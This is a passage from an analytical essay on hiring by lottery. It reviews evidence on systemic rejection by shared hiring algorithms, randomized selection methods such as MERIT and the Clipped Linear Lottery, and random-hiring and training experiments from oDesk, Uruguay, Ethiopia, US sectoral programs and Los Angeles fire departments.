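The results on systemic rejection are harder to interpret. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, and of those who applied for ten, 4 percent got none. If every position independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, about 3 percent of people would be rejected from all four and about one in 6,000 from all ten. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rates of the particular positions people applied for. For three firms, it is how often all three would reject if each judged a different, randomly chosen applicant. Real applicants were rejected everywhere more often than this baseline predicts,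 however many positions they applied for.

Reused game results are a more likely reason for the excess than identical models. The vendor stores the results of an applicant's games and reuses them for 330 days, so one bad performance affects every application in that period, and models that weigh the games in similar ways will reject the applicant for similar reasons. Employers shared 42 models, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one, so identical models explain little of the excess.

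Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so the 4 percent is about 21 people. People who find a job usually stop applying, so those who had already failed several times may be overrepresented in this group. More importantly, ten employers who judged well would also reject the same weak applicant more often than chance. The study did not measure how good the applicants were or how well the scores predicted their work, so it cannot separate shared mistakes from shared good judgment.

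For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Because the rate of total rejection in that experiment closely matched the independent baseline, they suggest that the excess may be distinctive to centralized software.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the economists in that experiment deliberately made the applicants equally appealing, so employers had little real difference in quality to agree about.

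A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants were not hopeless. Because the software always gives the same result for the same data, the researchers could calculate how 939 applicants would have done with each of 495 models. Even the least successful applicant passed 52. Real applicants apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, though. When the simulation limited people to positions that shared applicants with the jobs they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent. Passing a model only meant that a recruiter might look at the application. The study has no data on interviews or hiring, and it covers only one vendor, whose games may behave differently from software that reads résumés.

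### The case for adding chance

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, had earlier developed a moral argument about such systems with a legal scholar. They first concede that a single employer that interviews only people with purple shoelaces mostly harms itself. In their view, the employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently, so an arbitrary rejection does not by itself wrong them, unlike a rejection based on race or one that breaks a promise about the criteria.

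When most employers use the same system, its quirks shut the same people out of a whole area of life. Such a serious harm needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even an accurate rule may not be justified if the only argument for it is that it helps companies.

Their remedy is to make decisions less uniform. Employers can't correct the individual errors because they can't tell which applicants the software has misjudged. But several models can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two at random, the number of mistakes stays the same, but Juan and Alice each have an even chance of an interview with each employer. With ten employers, either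 one's risk of being rejected by all of them is about one in 1,000.

This should appeal to employers more than an equal lottery, since they lose no accuracy and let in nobody unqualified. It also puts chance into the minimum itself, which is where the pymetrics applicants failed. But it needs good models that make different decisions, and Bommasani and colleagues note that even models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if they were trained on the same data. For the same reason, breaking up a dominant vendor might not be enough.

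Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) add two arguments for randomizing in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. One rests on Broome's theory of claims. They read it as favoring a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds, rather than a ranking or a lottery with equal odds.

Another argument for a lottery is that predictions about people are less certain than a list of scores suggests. In one widely used set of American census data, 95 percent of people share their recorded characteristics with some high earners and some low earners. A model cannot reliably tell such people apart, but a ranking will still put one above the other every time.

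Jain and colleagues usually favor randomizing only part of the selection. If there are places for a quarter of applicants, the top eighth might be accepted outright, and the next quarter would enter a lottery for the remaining places, with odds weighted by score. In simulations with normally distributed claims, this approach lowered the decision-maker's expected benefit by about 2 percent and reduced systemic rejection by more than 20 percent when at least three decision-makers used it.

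They also tried several methods on Swiss records of unemployed people, aiming to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. About 44 percent of the people in the data were out of work that long. Among the quarter with the highest predictions from a random forest, a common type of model, the share was 64.3 percent. They then trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. People in the top quarter of all 11 models' predictions got help automatically, and the others had a chance that depended on how many models placed them there. Almost a third of the places went by lot, yet the share fell only to 64.1 percent. With decision trees, a less stable type of model, nearly three-quarters of the places went by lot and the share fell from 62.9 to 61.5 percent.

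These losses are small because the draw includes only people on whom the models disagree. They may be larger in hiring, where the employer cares how good someone is and not just whether they pass. In the simulations, the losses grow when places are scarcer.

Another of their methods identifies people who are unlike most others in the data and holds an equal draw among them for the places that any of them would have won. This could in principle help applicants with unusual careers. But it offered little in the Swiss test, where about 20 percent of people were entered in a draw for at most 3 percent of the places. Their chance of a place was between 1 and 4 percent, compared with 25 percent for people in general.

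### Bias and accountability

Choosing at random among models can help an individual applicant without helping the applicant's group. Suppose an employer has five models, each of which passes 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, though they disagree about which ones. Picking a model at random changes who passes, but the pass rates are still 60 and 45 percent. The models are quite likely to share a gap like this if they were all trained on data about the same mostly white staff. Weighted draws have a similar problem, because a score that underrates a group also lowers its members' odds. An employer has to correct this kind of bias in the scores or the minimum.

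Applicants may also find a random decision harder to challenge. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over a missing certificate can send it or earn one, but she has nothing to correct if she lost a draw. A dishonest employer could also blame a draw for a decision it made on other grounds. Randomization makes auditing harder too. The simulation with 939 applicants was possible only because the software gave the same answer every time. Auditors of a randomized system would need a record of each applicant's chances as well as the results.

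This is more a reason to keep good records than to avoid lotteries. Human recruiters are also inconsistent, and they leave no record of each candidate's odds. Jain and colleagues concluded that this inconsistency does not already provide enough randomness, because human prejudice tends to fall on the same groups repeatedly. They also accept that some decisions should never be random. A criminal court, for example, must judge each defendant on the evidence, whereas job applicants compete for something that only a few of them can have.

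### MERIT and uncertain scores

In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) give a mathematical version of the objection about lost accuracy. They prove that a decision-maker who knows the probability of each possible error can always do at least as well, on average, without randomizing. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to draw lots. For example, if there is a 51 percent chance that Nora is a better paralegal than Luis, a firm that only wants the better paralegal should hire Nora.

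Goldberg and colleagues, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, think that decision-makers often don't know these probabilities. They may know only that a candidate's quality lies within a range. The researchers' method, MERIT, starts from such ranges. If one candidate's range lies entirely above another's, that candidate is better, but if the ranges overlap, either could be better.

MERIT then sets each candidate's chance of being hired so that the employer does as well as possible under the least favorable ranking that fits the ranges. The employer does better the more posts it fills with the truly best candidates. Nora scored 88 on the drafting test and Luis scored 80. Suppose the test could be wrong by up to five points either way. Nora's range is then 83 to 93 and Luis's is 75 to 85, so they overlap. Choosing Nora outright gives the firm no chance of hiring the better candidate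 when Luis is better. A coin toss gives it a 50 percent chance whoever is better, and no other odds guarantee as much. If the test could be wrong by only three points, the ranges would not overlap and Nora would be certain to get the job.

MERIT also guarantees that a clearly worse candidate never gets a place while a clearly better one goes without. An equal lottery above a minimum does not guarantee this, and Goldberg and colleagues think both applicants and selectors would find the resulting choices unacceptable. Carey would disagree, since he thinks the better candidate has no special claim. But an employer who wants to draw lots only between candidates it cannot tell apart by its tests has a good reason to prefer MERIT.

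The method has some odd results, however. Suppose four candidates have these ranges on a ten-point scale:

| Candidate | Range | Chance with one post | Chance with two posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 7 to 9 | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Ben | 4 to 8 | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| Cara | 3 to 6 | 0 | 33 percent |
| Dev | 3 to 6 | 0 | 33 percent |

Ben's chance of being hired falls when the employer adds a second post. With one post, only Ana or Ben could be the best candidate. With two, Ana is certain to be among the best two, and any of the other three could be the second. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid lowering a candidate's chance when a post is added while keeping MERIT's worst-case guarantee.

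A one-point difference in score can also decide whether a candidate enters the lottery. With the five-point margin, Luis would have an even chance if he scored 78 and no chance if he scored 77.

### The Clipped Linear Lottery

The same researchers later proposed a method that avoids such jumps. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, call it the Clipped Linear Lottery, though the formula itself is older. A candidate's chance rises in a straight line with the score:

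chance = slope × score + b

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The employer chooses the slope, and b is whatever value makes the chances add up to the number of posts.

With two posts, a slope of 1, and five candidates scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the scores add up to 2.5, which is 0.5 more than the number of posts. Taking 0.1 from each candidate would give the last one a negative chance, so that candidate gets 0 and the other four share the reduction equally, losing 0.125 each. The chances are then 0.775, 0.675, 0.375, 0.175 and 0, which add up to 2.

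| Rule | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Average score of those hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, slope 2 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, slope 1 | 77.5% | 67.5% | 37.5% | 17.5% | 0 | 0.74 |
| Equal lottery with a minimum of 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.63 |

A steeper slope brings the result closer to ranking, and a flatter one closer to an equal lottery among everyone. In this example, a slope of 2 loses very little quality but leaves the fourth candidate with no chance.

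The main guarantee is that if one candidate's score changes, the changes in everyone's chances add up to no more than twice the slope times the change in score. If the fourth candidate scores 0.29 instead of 0.3, for example, their chance drops from 50 percent to zero under the equal lottery, but only from 17.5 to about 16.8 percent under the Clipped Linear Lottery. Applicants near the line therefore have much less reason to dispute a single mark. Adding a post also never lowers anyone's chance, whereas it can under MERIT.

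Goldberg and colleagues also prove that no equally steady method can pick high scorers much better in the worst case. Unless the slope is very flat, an employer that hires one applicant in ten loses at most about 11 percent more than the smallest loss any such method could guarantee.

The method doesn't guarantee that a clearly better candidate is hired ahead of a worse one. With a slope of 1, the top scorer is not hired 22.5 percent of the time, and when that happens, at least one post goes to someone who scored 0.5 or less. The method also assumes that the size of score differences is meaningful, while MERIT uses only the order of the ranges. That assumption is strong for a score like pymetrics's, where the step from 0.4 to 0.5 may not mean the same as the step from 0.8 to 0.9.

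The formula solves part of an earlier problem with weighted lotteries, where Nora's odds against Luis depended on whether the firm counted points from the pass mark or from zero. That choice no longer matters, because b adjusts for it. But the firm still has to choose the slope. If each point on the drafting test adds one percentage point to a candidate's chance, Nora has a 54 percent chance and Luis 46 percent. If each point adds five, their chances are 70 and 30 percent.

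The researchers designed both methods mainly for peer review and research grants, and tested them on data from two large AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. In those settings, several reviewers score each proposal, so MERIT's ranges can come from their disagreement. An employer could likewise use the spread between scores from several interviewers or models, but an employer with only a single score from a vendor would have to guess how wide the ranges should be.

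Neither method was designed to prevent systemic rejection. If ten employers used the Clipped Linear Lottery with the same five scores, a slope of 1 and independent draws, the candidate who scored 0.3 would have about a 15 percent chance of losing all ten draws. The candidate who scored 0 would be certain to lose them all, even if the vendor's score was wrong.

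## Training as an alternative or addition to the lottery

An applicant who scores far below everyone else will lose under any of these formulas. She needs a better test if her score is wrong, but if it is right, she needs training before a chance at the job can help her. The law firm imagined by Arif Khan and colleagues uses a lottery and also trains the people it hires, and the training may do more good than the lottery.

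### Who gets the training

An employer can train the people who win the lottery, train others to qualify for it, or give extra help to recruits who start with a disadvantage. These options have different effects on the "before" problem, that privilege helps people gain qualifications, and the "after" problem, that winning one contest helps people win the next.

| Who gets the training | Effect on the "before" problem | Effect on the "after" problem |
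| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who wins the draw | The employer can drop whatever it teaches from the minimum | Winners pull further ahead of losers |
| People below the minimum | More of them can enter the draw | Those who lose still have a qualification to use elsewhere |
| Disadvantaged recruits | None, since they have already been hired | They can catch up with colleagues before the next promotion |

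The law firm trains only its winners. That makes the job more valuable, and so makes losing the draw more costly.

Suppose Luis, who went to night school, wins the firm's draw against Nora, who had two internships, and Nora is hired a month later. If the firm promotes on merit, Luis starts at a disadvantage because he scored eight points lower than Nora on the drafting test. A mentor and paid study time could close that gap, much like the tutoring that Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich later proposed for a disadvantaged student. In the United States, the firm should offer such help to anyone with a low score or little experience, whatever their race or sex.

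Training people up to the minimum addresses the "before" problem most directly, but it is expensive for one employer. Suppose the firm pays for ten people to earn a paralegal certificate at $3,000 each. The pool grows from 60 to 70, and the ten newcomers together win an average of 0.43 of the three posts. The firm spends $30,000, which averages out to about $70,000 per newcomer hired. The spending is much easier to justify if other firms also accept the certificate, but then most of the benefit goes to them and to the trainees.

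In their 2022 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues follow Fishkin in distinguishing fairness in a single decision from fairness in the opportunities that prepare people for it. The law firm's lottery is meant to address both at once by treating a job as a chance to learn. That works only if people learn from the job or gain something else they can use later.

### Jobs given out at random

Employers tend to choose applicants who would have done well anyway, so it is hard to measure a job's effects by comparing people who got one with those who didn't. Several economists have avoided this problem by letting chance decide who was hired.

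Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested random hiring on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. She invited data-entry workers who charged no more than $3 an hour to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet. She hired 952 of the 3,767 applicants at random and posted a public rating of their work, as oDesk required. About three-quarters of those hired had never had a job on the site.

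In the next two months, 12 percent of the beginners she had not hired found work on oDesk, and that group earned about $10 on average. Among the beginners she hired and gave an ordinary short review, 30 percent found further work, and average earnings were $27. The same job and review had no measurable benefit for people who already had experience on the site.

The beginners cannot have learned much, since they worked less than eight hours on average and got no guidance. The timing also suggests that the job helped them by giving employers evidence of their ability. While they were doing the job, other employers could see that someone had hired them but could not see a rating, and the beginners were no more likely than the control group to get other work. Their prospects improved as soon as the ratings appeared.

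Pallais gave some workers a more detailed review, which raised experienced workers' average earnings from $101 to $187. But among workers with good overall ratings, a detailed review showing a missed deadline lowered earnings by about $35.

An employer can give applicants evidence of their skills without hiring them. *Job Search and Hiring with Two sided Limited Information About Workseekers Skills* (2021) describes an experiment that gave jobseekers certificates of their skills. Their employment rate rose by 5 percentage points and weekly earnings by 34 percent. The law firm could likewise give all 60 applicants a signed record of their drafting scores, which would cost almost nothing and would help many of the 57 who lose the draw. The firm should let each applicant decide whether to show the record to anyone.

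### Student jobs in Uruguay

Uruguay has run a much larger job lottery since 2012. Yo Estudio y Trabajo ("I study and work") offers students aged 16 to 20 a part-time job for 9 to 12 months, mostly in state-owned companies such as the electricity and water utilities. Applicants must be enrolled in education and must never have held a formal job for more than 90 days in a row. The program draws names in each locality, and the companies cannot choose whom they get. Administrators match winners to posts by commuting distance and school timetable, not by skill.

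Le Barbanchon, Ubfal and Araya (2023), in *The Effects of Working While in School*, compared lottery winners and losers among more than 90,000 applicants. Two years after the program, participants earned 8 percent more. The rules forbade employers to keep them in the same job, and fewer than 5 percent ever worked for the same company again, so the gain did not come from simply staying on.

*The Lasting Effects of Working While in School* (Ferrando, Katzkowicz and colleagues, 2025) followed the same applicants for seven years and found that participants were still earning 11 percent more, or about $650 a year. They were slightly more likely to have a job in any given month, and their monthly wages were 6 percent higher. From the third year on, men gained 17 percent and women 8 percent. Students from poor households gained about as much as other students.

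By the seventh year, participants had 0.27 more years of schooling and 0.7 more years of work experience than they would otherwise have had. Ferrando and colleagues estimate that the schooling would raise earnings by 2.7 to 3.8 percent and the experience by 1.4 to 3.5 percent. Together they would raise earnings by about 4 to 7 percent, so at least a third of the earnings gain has some other cause. Some of it may come from participants more often holding regular contracts with a monthly salary, which tend to pay better.

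### Factory jobs in Ethiopia

The closest match to hiring by lottery above a minimum comes from Ethiopia, where the results were disappointing. Between 2010 and 2013, five companies that bottled water, grew vegetables or flowers, or made shoes or clothes were each hiring a group of workers. Applicants had to be healthy and to have finished sixth, eighth or tenth grade, depending on the company, and between 75 and 95 percent passed. Researchers then drew lots among those who passed and agreed to take part. They gave 304 people a job offer, 285 a cash grant of about $300 with some business training, and the other 358 neither.

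Most people who took the jobs quit within months. Blattman and Dercon (2018), in *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, found that a year later the job offer had not raised income or employment but had increased health problems. Workers had complained of dust, chemical fumes and fainting from long hours on their feet. The grant, by contrast, had raised earnings by a third.

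Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2020) found in *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* that the effects of both had disappeared after five years. Only about one in six people still did factory work, including those who had won a job offer. The study was large enough to rule out all but small gains in income. One weakness is that the companies kept poor records and may have hired some of the losers soon after the draw, but this probably matters little because turnover was so high.

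Employers did not object much to hiring at random. Blattman and colleagues approached roughly 300 firms, and more than three-quarters were open to the study. Many already filled such jobs on a first-come, first-served basis with hardly any interview. Most were ineligible because they were not about to hire a large enough batch of workers.

### Why the results differ

People who lost the Ethiopian lottery missed very little, because the jobs paid $1 to $1.50 a day and people in the study used factory work mainly to get by until they found something better. In Uruguay, the losers worked in formal jobs for less than three months of the program year, while the winners had clerical work at well-known companies and stayed in school. On oDesk, the losers lacked a public rating and had few ways to get one. A job seems to help people later when it gives them skills, contacts or evidence of their ability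 that they could not soon get elsewhere.

This is a difficulty for the lottery because employers lose least by drawing lots for simple jobs with high turnover, which are often the jobs that teach people least. A paralegal job probably develops people more than bottling water does, but a law firm would lose a lot by not ranking applicants for it.

These experiments compare people who got a job with people who didn't, so they don't quite measure the effect of a lottery either. When an employer switches from ranking to a lottery, the number of jobs stays the same, so the lottery winner's gain must be weighed against the loss to the person whom ranking would have hired. The switch adds to people's development overall only if the people hired by lottery get more out of the job than those hired by ranking would have.

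On oDesk, a lottery would probably have increased the total benefit to workers. Ranking by experience would have given the jobs to people who gained nothing from them, while a draw would have given many to beginners, who did gain. In Uruguay, poorer and better-off students gained about equally, so moving a job from a better-off student to a poorer one would share the benefit more fairly but not increase it.

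### Training after a screen and a draw

Some American training programs select people almost the same way the law firm does. They screen applicants, and researchers then assign places at random among those who pass to create a fair comparison group. These "sectoral" programs train low-income people for jobs in one growing industry, help them find work there, and stay in touch afterwards.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four such evaluations, covering eight programs and 6,465 people. The table gives the latest results for the three evaluations with long follow-ups, and separately for Per Scholas, one of the four training providers in the WorkAdvance trial.

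| Program | Training | Latest follow-up | Gain in earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WorkAdvance, all four providers | 2 to 32 weeks, in several industries | About 6 to 7 years | 12 percent |
| Per Scholas, New York | 15 weeks in information technology | Average over 10 years | About 15 percent |
| Project Quest, San Antonio | 1 to 3 years, mainly in health care | Year 11 | 15 percent |
| Year Up, eight cities | 6 months of classes and a 6-month internship | Year 7 | 30 percent |

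The Per Scholas figure comes from Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, updated in November 2025. The Year Up figure, which amounts to $8,251 a year, comes from a February 2026 update by Social Programs That Work. But St. Nick's Alliance, another WorkAdvance provider, had little effect on earnings in the second year.

These gains are larger than those from most job training, and they have lasted longer. They come mainly from better-paid work rather than a higher chance of having a job. Two years after people entered WorkAdvance, the share with a job paying more than $15 an hour had risen from 20.8 to 26.3 percent.

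The gains seem to come from more than job placement. Two of the WorkAdvance providers began by sending many people straight into jobs and later trained more of them first. Katz and colleagues found some evidence in this change that the training was crucial, though the people who enrolled later may have differed in other ways. This evidence fits the Ethiopian result, where winners got a job but little training. So the law firm's promise to train its recruits may matter as much as how it picks them.

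### People below the minimum, and above a maximum

The programs' screening was fairly strict. WorkAdvance providers required reading and math skills at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, and Per Scholas required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Applicants also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which screened out people with little motivation, and some providers required a drug test. Katz and colleagues note that those who passed were probably more motivated, and better at math and reading, than most people in programs for the disadvantaged.

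The trials therefore don't show how the rejected applicants would have done. They might not have kept up with the course, in which case screening is part of the reason the programs work. Less selective programs for young people, such as the federal Job Corps, have raised earnings by less than 10 percent after three or four years. But they also differ from Year Up in their training and in the jobs they lead to, so screening may account for only part of the difference in earnings gains.

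Some evidence suggests that people with weak skills can gain the most from a short-term job. *Employment Exposure* (Godlonton, 2018) studied young men in urban Malawi who had randomly assigned chances of getting one. The benefits were largest among those who did badly on a reading and arithmetic test, the people a minimum test score would keep out. Project Quest offers another way to include them, since it supports students for longer if they first need to improve their basic reading and math.

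Per Scholas also turns away people who are too well qualified. According to Social Programs That Work, the program looks for applicants who can complete the course but could not easily find a good job without it. Uruguay similarly excluded students with more than 90 days of continuous formal work. On oDesk, too, beginners were the ones who benefited from an ordinary first job and review.

If the law firm mainly wanted to spread opportunities to learn, it could set a maximum as well as a minimum qualification for one of its three posts, reserving it for certified paralegals who had never worked in a law office. Nora, with her two internships, could enter the draw only for the other two posts. This would direct the training to people who had had less of it, and the firm would not have to weigh anyone's whole life history. It would also exclude some of the strongest applicants from that post,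 so the firm would do this only if it cared a good deal about developing people.

### Who pays

The economist Gary Becker explained in 1964 why employers are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere. Suppose $6,000 of training makes a paralegal worth $3,000 more a year to any law firm for five years. If rival firms would raise her pay by the full $3,000, her employer has to match them or lose her. Either way, it recovers none of the $6,000, even though the training produces $15,000 of extra work.

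In practice, changing jobs is a nuisance, and other firms may not know how good she is. Suppose her employer therefore needs to raise her pay by only $1,500 to keep her, but still loses a quarter of its trained paralegals each year. It can expect to recover about $4,600 over five years, which is less than the training cost. Katz and colleagues call this a poaching externality and think it is one reason sectoral programs can achieve so much. These programs teach widely useful skills that employers value but do not want to pay for.

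Pallais makes the same argument about evidence of ability. The first employer to hire a beginner takes a risk. In her experiment, about 18 percent of the people she hired never returned the file or logged any hours. If a beginner turns out to be good, a public rating lets other employers compete for the worker, so the first employer bears the cost while the worker gets most of the benefit. A firm that hires novices by lottery would face this problem every year.

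Beginners could in principle pay for their own training by accepting very low wages, but minimum wage laws limit this, and many could not afford it. Apprenticeships are a partial solution. In the example, if a trainee accepted $2,000 less in pay during training, the firm's cost would fall to $4,000. The firm would then expect to gain about $600, and she would still gain from higher pay later.

Others can share the cost of training too. German apprentices earn much less than skilled workers, and the state pays for the vocational schools they attend alongside their work. In American construction, unions and employers often run apprenticeships together and fund them from a contribution for every hour worked, so a contractor that hires away a newly trained electrician has usually helped pay for the training. Arif Khan and colleagues argued for making hiring less substantive than college admissions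 because companies train recruits at their own expense, but such arrangements weaken that argument.

Training can be a good use of public money. In the WorkAdvance trial, Per Scholas had a net cost of about $4,500 per person, and participants earned almost $29,000 more over five years. Ferrando and colleagues project that the Uruguayan program will pay for itself through participants' higher tax payments by the time they are 46, although this assumes that the students' work was worth half their wages.

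Such estimates could be too favorable if participants took jobs that others would have had. Ferrando and colleagues could not test whether this happened. Sectoral programs reduce the risk by training people for jobs that employers have trouble filling, but a lottery for an existing vacancy cannot reduce it because every winner takes a job that someone else would have had.

### When apprenticeship rules allowed a draw

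American apprenticeships once had an official version of the lottery above a minimum. Regulations that the US Labor Department issued in 1978 gave sponsors, the employers or joint committees that run registered programs, four ways to choose apprentices:

- rank the people in a pool of eligible applicants;
- choose at random from that pool;
- choose from among the employer's current staff;
- use another method that the authorities had approved.

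The pool could include everyone of legal working age, or only those who met further standards. A sponsor that set further standards had to state the score required for each and show that the score was related to performance in the apprenticeship. A sponsor that selected at random had to announce the time, the place and the number of apprentices it would choose, let applicants and the public watch, and have an impartial outsider supervise the draw.

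The rule therefore required evidence for the cut-off, which is where evidence matters most in a lottery. Chicago's cut-off of 89 for firefighters could hardly have met this standard.

A new rule in December 2016 removed the list of methods. Sponsors could now choose apprentices by any method, as long as they applied it consistently, followed disability law, did not treat people differently by race or sex, and complied with the Uniform Guidelines. Lotteries were still allowed, but the rule no longer named them as one of a few recognized methods or gave detailed instructions for running one. The condition about the Uniform Guidelines may not last, given the EEOC's plans for them. In July 2025 the Labor Department also proposed removing the affirmative-action requirements from the apprenticeship rule.

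A lottery suits apprenticeships better than most jobs. Applicants have not yet learned the trade, so a test of trade knowledge would mostly show who has relatives in it. The training is long and leads to a qualification that other employers recognize, so a place is valuable. But the length of the training is also a reason to rank applicants by ability.

### Reasons to study

A lottery also changes what people do before they apply. Suppose a job at the law firm is worth $75,000 more to an applicant over several years than her next-best option. The certificate costs her $3,000 in fees and lost wages, and only this firm values it.

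If the firm ranks its applicants, someone who expects to finish fortieth has no reason to take the course, while someone who expects to finish fourth has a strong reason to study harder, since overtaking the person in third place is worth $75,000. In an equal lottery among 60 certified applicants, each has a one-in-twenty chance of being hired, worth $3,750 on average. That is more than the certificate costs, so people who would never have been hired under a ranking now have a reason to qualify, but nobody has a reason to learn more than the certificate requires.

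By the same arithmetic, if the certificate is worth more than it costs, more people will take the course, and each new one lowers everybody's odds. This continues until 75 people are certified, when each person's chance of a job is worth $3,000, the cost of the certificate. Together they have spent $225,000, as much as the three jobs are worth to the winners. A real certificate has other uses, so the waste would be smaller, but a lottery for a few very good jobs could still draw many people into courses that do not pay off.

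The employer may also end up with weaker recruits, even if nobody learns less. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants and a cut-off at the average score, about 100 people score within a quarter of a standard deviation below the cut-off. If they all study just enough to pass, the pool grows from 500 to about 600, and the expected score of a lottery winner falls from 0.80 to 0.67 standard deviations above the original average.

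How much a lottery weakens the incentive to excel depends on what other employers do. If one law firm draws lots and the rest rank, applicants still have good reasons to excel. If the whole profession drew lots, the reward for excelling would have to come after hiring, through raises and promotions. An employer could also use a weighted lottery, as Dutch medical schools did. If each extra point on the drafting test raised an applicant's chance by half a percentage point, it would be worth $375 to her, compared with nothing in an equal draw.

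There is little direct evidence on how people respond to a hiring lottery. In Uruguay, students who won jobs by lottery had to stay enrolled to keep them, and winning led to more schooling, mostly because more of them stayed in high school. This suggests that people will meet a condition for a good job if they realistically can. It does not show how many young people enrolled in order to enter the lottery.

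A drawback of a maximum qualification is that it gives people a reason not to gain experience. A Uruguayan student who had worked for 80 days and hoped to win a place at the electricity company would have had a reason to quit before day 91. The law firm would create a similar problem if it reserved a post for people who had never worked in a law office, since a month as a temp would then make an applicant ineligible. Allowing up to a year of experience would avoid most of this problem while still excluding people with a long head start.

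## Running the draw and whether applicants accept it

An employer can draw lots for places at a test, for interviews, for the jobs themselves, or for the order in which new recruits choose their posts. It can truthfully promise applicants an equal chance in all four cases, but the promise is worth much more in some than in others.

### What the employer draws for

Suppose the law firm's interviewers can judge all 60 certified paralegals accurately. The table compares four ways of filling the three posts. For each, it shows applicants' chances of a job by their rank among the 60, and the recruits' average ability in standard deviations above the average certified applicant.

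| Method | Best | 10th | 20th | 30th | Weakest | Average ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview all 60, hire the best three | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Draw 12 for interview, hire the best three | 20% | 16% | 5% | 0.5% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Interview all 60, draw three from the best 12 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Draw three from all 60 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

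If the firm draws lots for interviews and then ranks the interviewees, the 30th-best applicant has a one-in-five chance of an interview but only about a one-in-200 chance of a job. Once interviewed, she gets a job only if no more than two of the other 11 interviewees are better. Everyone from 20th place down, about two-thirds of the applicants, would have a better chance of a job if the firm drew lots for the jobs instead.

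Interviewing everyone and then drawing among the best 12 gives the firm better recruits than drawing first. But it requires 60 interviews instead of 12.

Bierson (2021), in *Ethics and Job Apps*, describes hiring undergraduate research assistants by lottery. Marshall Bierson, then a doctoral student in philosophy, set applicants a short assignment, marked it pass or fail, and chose at random among those who passed. He wanted to spare applicants a "treadmill" on which everyone spends longer and longer polishing applications and nobody gets ahead. For academic jobs, he would prefer to draw three to five qualified people by lot for interview and let them compete. He accepts that this puts those few back on the treadmill, but far fewer people would waste their effort.

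Another of his options is to draw one person and use the interview only to confirm that the person is suitable. This keeps the chances equal if the interviewers reject only people who can't do the job. If they keep drawing until they meet someone outstanding, they are ranking the applicants. The firm should therefore write down the grounds for rejection before the first interview.

### Two fire departments in Los Angeles

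Los Angeles turned to a lottery after a round of firefighter hiring went badly in 2013. More than 13,000 people applied for fewer than 100 posts, according to *Recommendations for Improving the Recruiting and Hiring of Los Angeles Firefighters*, a RAND study by Hardison, Lim and colleagues (2015). The city excluded thousands of them because their paperwork did not arrive in the first 60 seconds of a filing period (Los Angeles Times, *Report calls for another overhaul in hiring of LAFD firefighters*). Nearly a third of the 70 people it hired were related to its firefighters, and only one was a woman.

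The mayor stopped hiring in March 2014 and commissioned the RAND study. Before RAND published it, the city hastily introduced a lottery to narrow down 10,000 applicants. The first class chosen this way had 43 recruits, four of them women.

RAND advised the city to run electronic background checks and other screening before any draw, so that unqualified people would not take up places. Suppose half of the 10,000 applicants would fail a background check and the next stage has room for 500. If the city draws first, each qualified applicant has a 5 percent chance of a place, and about half the places go to people the city will later reject. Checking everyone first raises that chance to 10 percent. Checking people in random order until 500 had passed would have the same effect.

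RAND's *Changes Recommended to City of Los Angeles' Firefighter Recruiting and Selection Process* (2015) suggests ranking applicants on aptitude tests while recruiting minority applicants who are likely to do well on them. Chaitra Hardison, the study's lead author, said that replacing the lottery with merit-based screening would be ideal in the long run. But RAND also told the city that it still had to demonstrate that its hiring criteria predicted who would be a good firefighter, and the case for replacing the lottery depends on finding tests that do. RAND did not study the hiring changes that the city made in July 2014, so its advice does not assess how well the lottery worked.

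The Los Angeles County Fire Department used a computer program that staff called "the lottery". Officials said it randomly picked which applicants could take the test for entry-level jobs. Pringle (2015) reports in *L.A. County Fire Department workers could be fired in cheating scandal* that county auditors concluded the selection might not have been random at all and that managers had handpicked people. The auditors also found that 17 employees had passed on confidential interview material. Pringle counts at least 370 people employed as firefighters since 2012 who were related to current or retired members of the department, including 183 sons.

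The fire chief abolished the lottery and had an outside firm test every qualified applicant, more than 4,500 people in the first round. This removed one opportunity for favoritism, but a draw that outsiders could check would have removed it too.

### A draw that applicants can check

Applicants have good reason to distrust a draw they can't see. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025), an economics paper, mentions that fears of faked draws for affordable housing have led people to call for first-come, first-served waiting lists instead. Los Angeles's 60-second filing period shows that first come, first served can also be unfair.

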